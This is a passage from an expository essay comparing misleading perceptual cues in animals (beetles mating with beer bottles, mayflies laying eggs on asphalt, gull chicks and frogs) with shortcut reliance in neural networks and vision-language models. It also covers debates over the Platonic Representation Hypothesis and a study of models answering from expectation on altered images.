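*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the most ambitious case that the differences between evolved and trained perception will shrink. As vision models and language models grow, they increasingly represent the same things as similar, even though one kind learns from pictures and the other from text. The paper proposes that models are approaching a shared statistical model of reality, which it compares to Plato's ideal forms. If brains have also arrived at such a model, larger networks should become more brain-like, as *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) spells out.

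*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that some of the apparent convergence between models comes from how similarity is measured. Common similarity measures give unrelated models a score above zero, and the score grows with the number of units in a layer. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare, so their best match is higher by chance alone.

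Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling which caption belonged to which picture, which destroys any real relationship, and repeating the whole analysis many times. They set a threshold $\tau$ that only about 5% of shuffled scores exceed, then rescaled the real score $s$:

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\!\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

If shuffled pairs often score up to 0.5, for example, a raw score of 0.6 becomes only 0.2.

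They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models and 1,024 captioned pictures. A standard measure that compares the whole arrangement of the pictures had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's ability before the correction and 0.45 after it. A second measure compares only which ten pictures each model places closest to a given one. Chance agreement on this measure is about 1% regardless of model size, and the measure's correlation with ability stayed near 0.85 after the correction. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which things are neighbours, but not on the distances between them. They consider this a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, not a refutation.

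You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, replied that the two measures differ in two ways, since one covers the whole arrangement and uses distances, while the other compares only close neighbours and ignores distances. To separate these differences, the researchers joined all the pictures in each model by the shortest possible network of links and counted how many links two models shared. This covers the whole arrangement without requiring distances to agree. More capable models shared more links, even after the correction for chance, but the trend faded as the researchers required the lengths of the links to match more closely. Convergence therefore extends beyond close neighbours, but it still concerns which things belong together and not how similar they are.

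Even this convergence needn't extend to the features that models rely on. Two photographs of cows in pastures can be neighbours in a model's representation because of the cows, the grass, or both, and a caption may well mention both. Models trained on photographs and writing from the internet could agree because they have learned the same patterns in what people photograph and write about. To find out whether larger models also converge on core features, researchers would have to compare them on pictures that show cows and pastures separately.

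## Failures outside the laboratory, in animals and in deployed systems

Cues that normally occur together sometimes occur separately outside experiments. For example, when a brewery sells a new kind of bottle or a cow walks onto a beach, a perceiver that relied on the wrong cue makes a mistake. An evolutionary trap occurs when environmental change causes a once reliable cue to lead an animal to a harmful choice. Such traps are evidence that evolved perception can also depend on a few easily processed cues, as theory predicts wherever those cues have stayed reliable.

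### Beetles and beer bottles

Gwynne and Rentz (1983), in *Beetles on the Bottle*, reported that male jewel beetles in Western Australia tried to mate with discarded beer bottles. The bottles were shiny and golden brown, with small bumps near the base. Female jewel beetles are also large, shiny and golden brown, with dimpled wing covers. Before people threw bottles out of cars, probably nothing else on the ground looked like a female beetle.

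The biologists then placed four bottles on open ground. According to WGBH's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013), two of the bottles attracted beetles within 30 minutes. Six males mounted the bottles, and each stayed until the biologists removed it. One male they found stayed on its bottle while ants bit it. The bottles were dry and the beetles did not gather at the open end, so beer was not what attracted them.

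The evidence about which features attracted the males is much weaker. Gwynne and Rentz only suggested colour and the reflections from the bumps, and the four-bottle test varied neither. Gwynne told Live Science, in *Why Beetles Have Sex with Beer Bottles* (2011), that males had evolved to prefer the largest brown female they could find, because bigger females have more eggs. If so, a bottle might attract them more than any real female.

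According to WGBH, the breweries removed the bumps and the beetles lost interest. That would have been a rough test of whether the bumps, one of the suggested cues, attracted the beetles. But Gwynne told Live Science that the researchers had been unable to verify that the brewery changed its bottle because of their work.

### Mayflies and asphalt

Adult mayflies live only briefly and normally lay their eggs on water. *Why Do Mayflies Lay Their Eggs en Masse on Dry Asphalt Roads?* (Kriska, Horváth and Andrikovics, 1998) describes females laying them on a dry asphalt road beside a mountain creek near Budapest. Each female's packet contains 6,000 to 9,000 eggs, and eggs laid on asphalt die.

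Earlier researchers had assumed that mayflies used roads as landmarks for mating swarms. This could not explain the eggs on the roads, because mayflies don't lay on their landmarks. Kriska and colleagues suspected polarised light instead. Light waves can vibrate in many directions, but light reflected from a smooth, dark, level surface vibrates mostly horizontally. In nature, such a surface is usually water.

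To test this, the researchers laid sheets of different materials on the road and changed their positions at random. They repeatedly counted how many mayflies landed on a ten-centimetre square of each sheet in 30 seconds. The table adds up the landings from three evenings, two with one species and one with another. A dash means they did not use that material.

| Material | First species, May 1996 | First species, June 1996 | Second species, May 1997 |
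|---|---|---|---|
| Shiny black plastic | 530 | 217 | 241 |
| Shiny white plastic | 10 | – | – |
| Aluminium foil | 4 | – | – |
| Slightly shiny black cloth | – | 38 | – |
| Matt black cloth | – | – | 1 |
| Matt white cloth | – | 3 | 0 |

Neither shininess nor darkness alone was enough to attract many mayflies. The foil and the white plastic were shiny but attracted almost none, and the matt black cloth attracted only one. The black plastic was both dark and shiny, and it reflected strongly polarised light. The slightly shiny cloth polarised light much less and attracted fewer insects. The researchers found no temperature differences between the sheets that could explain the insects' choice.

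These experiments identify the cue far more convincingly than the four bottles did, but they still changed the material along with the polarisation. A cleaner test would keep the same dark, shiny surface and change only the direction in which the reflected light vibrates.

Polarisation also differs from the pasture around a cow because it comes from the water's own surface. It must have stayed informative through every change of weather and season the mayflies' ancestors met. It was a core feature, by the definitions used for networks, until people built roads. A cue can therefore be a property of the thing itself and still fail once something else shares it.

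### Gull chicks and frogs

Some mistakes appear only when a person presents an animal with something it would not normally meet. The biologist Niko Tinbergen used such tests to study behaviour that animals show without being taught. In *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study* (1948), he argued that this behaviour depends on a few "sign stimuli" rather than the whole scene. For example, a robin defending its territory will attack a tuft of red feathers but ignore a complete stuffed robin with a brown breast.

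Tinbergen's best-known example is the herring gull chick, which pecks at the red patch on its parent's yellow bill to get food. *Tinbergen revisited* (ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues, 2009) points out that in his original data from an experiment with cardboard heads, chicks pecked more at a black patch than at a red one. Textbooks nevertheless often cite the experiment as proof that chicks prefer red. Tinbergen later attributed the extra pecks at black to having shown the red model more often than the others, and adjusted the data. An essay by ten Cate, whose abstract Machteld (2013) reproduces, describes how Tinbergen's later accounts departed further from the original results.

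When ten Cate and colleagues repeated the experiment, red again did not rank first if they showed it more often than the other models, because the chicks lost interest in it. When they showed all the models equally often, the chicks preferred red. Tinbergen's conclusion was therefore right, although he never ran the experiment he later described.

In 1950, Tinbergen and Perdeck reported that gull chicks peck more at a thin red rod with three white rings than at a model of a parent's head. A stimulus that triggers a stronger response than the natural one is called supernormal. *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus* (Ross-Smith, 2009) tested 31 incubator-hatched chicks of a related species and found that they pecked the rod an average of 21.7 times in 30 seconds, compared with 17.1 for a model head.

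The reason the rod works so well is uncertain. Tinbergen and Perdeck thought it resembled the bill as a chick sees it from below, but when Ross-Smith made a model of that view, it got only 16.2 pecks, no better than the ordinary head. Alternatively, the rod may look like food. The chicks tended to choose food that was red, thin or striped, as some worms and insect larvae are, but Ross-Smith could not rule out that the preference is an accidental product of how the chick's nervous system works.

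Gull nests don't contain striped rods, so natural selection has not acted against pecking at them, and the behaviour is not an evolutionary trap. Chicks only need to respond more to a bill than to the other things around them. Similarly, training places few limits on how a network responds to pictures unlike those it was trained on. Another species can sometimes exploit these unconstrained responses. Ross-Smith gives the example of cuckoo chicks, whose large, colourful mouths and intense calls may stimulate host parents more than the hosts' own chicks do, though the evidence for this is disputed.

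*What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (Lettvin et al., 1959) reports that a frog chooses food only by its size and movement. It will leap at any small object that moves like an insect, including a dangled piece of meat, but will starve if the food around it doesn't move. In the wild, small moving things are usually prey, but the cue fails when a person supplies motionless food or moves something inedible.

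They gave no counts for these observations, but also recorded signals from single fibres in the optic nerve. One type of fibre responded to a small dark object moving through its part of the view, but not to a long straight edge. It did not respond when they waved a colour photograph of grass and flowers in front of the frog. It responded strongly when a fly-sized object moved across the photograph, but not when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together.

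The frog's eye separates small things that move on their own from the background before any signal reaches the brain. This fits the frog's choice of food well, but the experiment does not prove that these fibres trigger the strike, because the frogs lay still on a cork platform and could not hunt.

### Classifiers in new places

The commercial service that missed a cow on a beach is a similar case in a deployed system. Nobody tested the same cow against different backgrounds, so the evidence about the cause is no better than for the beetles.

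In a more systematic example, Beery and colleagues found that networks trained on wildlife camera pictures made many more errors at sites absent from the training pictures. A fixed camera photographs the same trees and rocks every day. If deer often visit one site and coyotes another, a network can reduce its errors by learning to recognise the sites. But new sites also differ in lighting and in how far away the animals are, so a drop in accuracy does not prove that the network relied on the background.

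Hospitals could create the same problem for programs that read X-rays. As an invented example, suppose that a training set has 1,000 chest X-rays from each of two hospitals. At one hospital, 300 of the patients have pneumonia, and at the other only 10 do. A program that recognises the hospital, perhaps from a label in the corner, can give every picture from the first hospital a higher risk. Now take one picture with pneumonia and one without, both at random, and count a tie as half right. The program ranks the pair correctly with probability

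$$\frac{300}{310}\cdot\frac{990}{1690}+\frac12\left(\frac{300}{310}\cdot\frac{700}{1690}+\frac{10}{310}\cdot\frac{990}{1690}\right)\approx 0.78 .$$

The model scores 78% without using any information from the lungs. It would do no better than guessing within any one hospital, so testing each hospital separately would reveal the problem.

### Answering from expectation

Vision-language models can also recognise a familiar object but report what is usually true of it instead of what the picture shows. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested five leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3. They used image generators and ordinary programs to make pictures of familiar things with something changed, such as a dog with five legs, and then asked neutral questions like "How many legs does this animal have?"

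All five models answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. The table shows their average accuracy in the main test.

| Picture | Change | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Birds and mammals | One extra leg | 2.1% |
| Car and shoe logos | Different number of stripes, circles or other parts | 6.1% |
| National flags | One star or stripe more or fewer | 9.3% |
| Chess pieces set up for a game | One piece missing or replaced | 26.3% |
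| Boards for chess, Go and other games | One row or column more or fewer | 2.3% |
| Optical illusions | In half, a change that reverses the right answer | 50.9% |
| Grids with a regular pattern | One cell that breaks the pattern | 22.4% |

The overall average accuracy was 17.05%, but the illusions raise it. A model that always gave the textbook answer would get the unaltered half of them right. Accuracy was 23.7% on the altered illusions and averaged 11.4% on the other six kinds of picture.

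About three-quarters of the models' answers to altered pictures were the ones that common knowledge or the surrounding pattern would suggest, so most of the errors were not random miscounts. The grids were new designs, so the models can't have remembered the right number for a cell, but they often gave the number that would have fitted the neighbouring cells. Expectations can therefore come from the rest of the picture as well as from earlier training.

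Two further experiments changed the strength of the expectation. Adding the subject's name to the picture, such as "Adidas" on an altered Adidas logo, lowered accuracy by 2 to 6 points. Removing or greatly changing the background raised accuracy from 17% to 38%, so the background was part of the cause. The share of expected answers fell by about 41 points, nearly twice as much as accuracy rose, because the models often gave some other wrong number instead.

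A simple decoder could read the number of legs from the vision part of the models with 95.3% accuracy, so poor visual encoding explains little of their failure with legs. Like the networks trained on Waterbirds, the models represented the relevant feature but did not rely on it. The altered pictures were sometimes hard for people too, who scored between about 45% and 96% under a time limit.

It can be reasonable to answer from expectation. For illustration, suppose that one bird in 100,000 has three legs, and that a perceiver mistakes two legs for three in 1% of pictures and recognises three legs 99% of the time. When it seems to see three, the chance that the bird really has three is

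$$\frac{0.00001\times 0.99}{0.00001\times 0.99+0.99999\times 0.01}\approx 0.001 .$$

The perceiver should answer "two" 999 times in 1,000. A male beetle that treats every large, brown, dimpled object as a female is also nearly always right in a world without bottles. But the pictures were altered to make "two" wrong, and the question is about the particular animal shown. A model that can't set its expectation aside would be a poor choice for inspecting products or medical scans, where the aim is to find rare exceptions.

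This was a controlled test of publicly available models, not a record of mistakes in everyday use. Vo and colleagues found similar behaviour in GPT-5 and Grok 4, but more capable models have since replaced all the models tested. Research on the problem continued in May 2026 with *CounterCount* (2026), which set out to diagnose the "knowledge bias" in how such models count.

### What corrects the mistake

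A cue loses its influence only if the harm from following it changes the perceiver or its descendants. For the mayflies, that change comes through selection. Suppose that ordinary mayflies lose a tenth of their eggs to asphalt, and that one mayfly in 10,000 inherits a tendency to avoid it. The ratio of avoiders to other mayflies then grows by a factor of $1/0.9$, or about 1.11, in each generation, and avoiders make up half of the population after about 87 generations. If ordinary mayflies lose only 1% of their eggs, this takes more than 900 generations.

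Selection can stop mayflies from mistaking roads for water only if a suitable variant exists. A mayfly that ignored polarised light would avoid roads but might also fail to find water. A suitable variant would have to sense and use some additional cue that distinguishes the two.

Learning is much faster than evolution, but it requires feedback during the animal's life. Ross-Smith found that gull chicks quickly adjusted their pecking with experience. Tinbergen reports that a male cichlid raised alone would court something as simple as a silvery ball, while males with normal experience never courted any model, however accurate. A female mayfly cannot learn from her mistake in this way because she gets no signal that her eggs have died.

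Networks get this feedback during training, when every wrong answer changes the weights. After release, the weights usually stay fixed, so a classifier can repeat its mistake indefinitely at a new site. To correct it, somebody has to notice the failure, collect labelled pictures in which the old cue is misleading, and retrain the network, though this can still take far less time than 87 generations of mayflies.

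Prompts can also give vision-language models information without changing their weights, but this hardly helped with the altered pictures. When Vo and colleagues told the models to check their answers and rely only on the image, accuracy improved only slightly. Showing them examples of altered animals did not help, and some models' responses included doubts about whether the examples were valid.

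As the models reasoned at greater length, their accuracy on a subset of the questions rose to about 40%, then declined. Models may also reason longer about questions they find hard, which could explain the decline even if long reasoning doesn't cause errors. Models trained specifically to count averaged 36%, about twice the score of the five leading models. This suggests that training can weaken the bias, although these models also differed from the others in other ways.

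People can also restore the old conditions instead of changing the perceiver. Kriska and colleagues saw no breeding behaviour above the lighter or rougher patches of asphalt, so a different road surface might protect the eggs. In another example, from WGBH, hummingbirds mistook red insulators on electric fences for flowers and died if their beaks touched the wire. The manufacturer stopped using red paint. Removing the background from a picture before a model processes it is a similar remedy. All of these remedies require somebody to know which cue is causing the trouble.

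### Failures without rates

These cases show that a cue can mislead a perceiver, but not how often it does. Gwynne and Rentz counted six males on four bottles, but not the males that flew past or found females. The mayfly counts compare one surface with another and don't measure what fraction of the creek's eggs ended up on the road. People also remember and publish strange failures more readily than ordinary successes. The study of beetles and bottles, for example, won an Ig Nobel Prize, an award for research that makes people laugh.

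Vo and colleagues could measure how often the models fail only because they chose altered pictures that contradict what is usually true. If one picture in 1,000 were like this and the models answered all the others correctly, their overall accuracy would be about 99.9%, even with 17% accuracy on the altered pictures.

We therefore can't tell from these cases whether networks rely on misleading cues more or less often than animals do. To compare them, we would need a random sample of the decisions each makes in its ordinary surroundings, a record of which were wrong, and a test of which cue was responsible. We would also have to weigh the errors by their consequences, since missing a cow has very little effect on a classifier, while a mayfly that chooses the road loses all the eggs she lays there.
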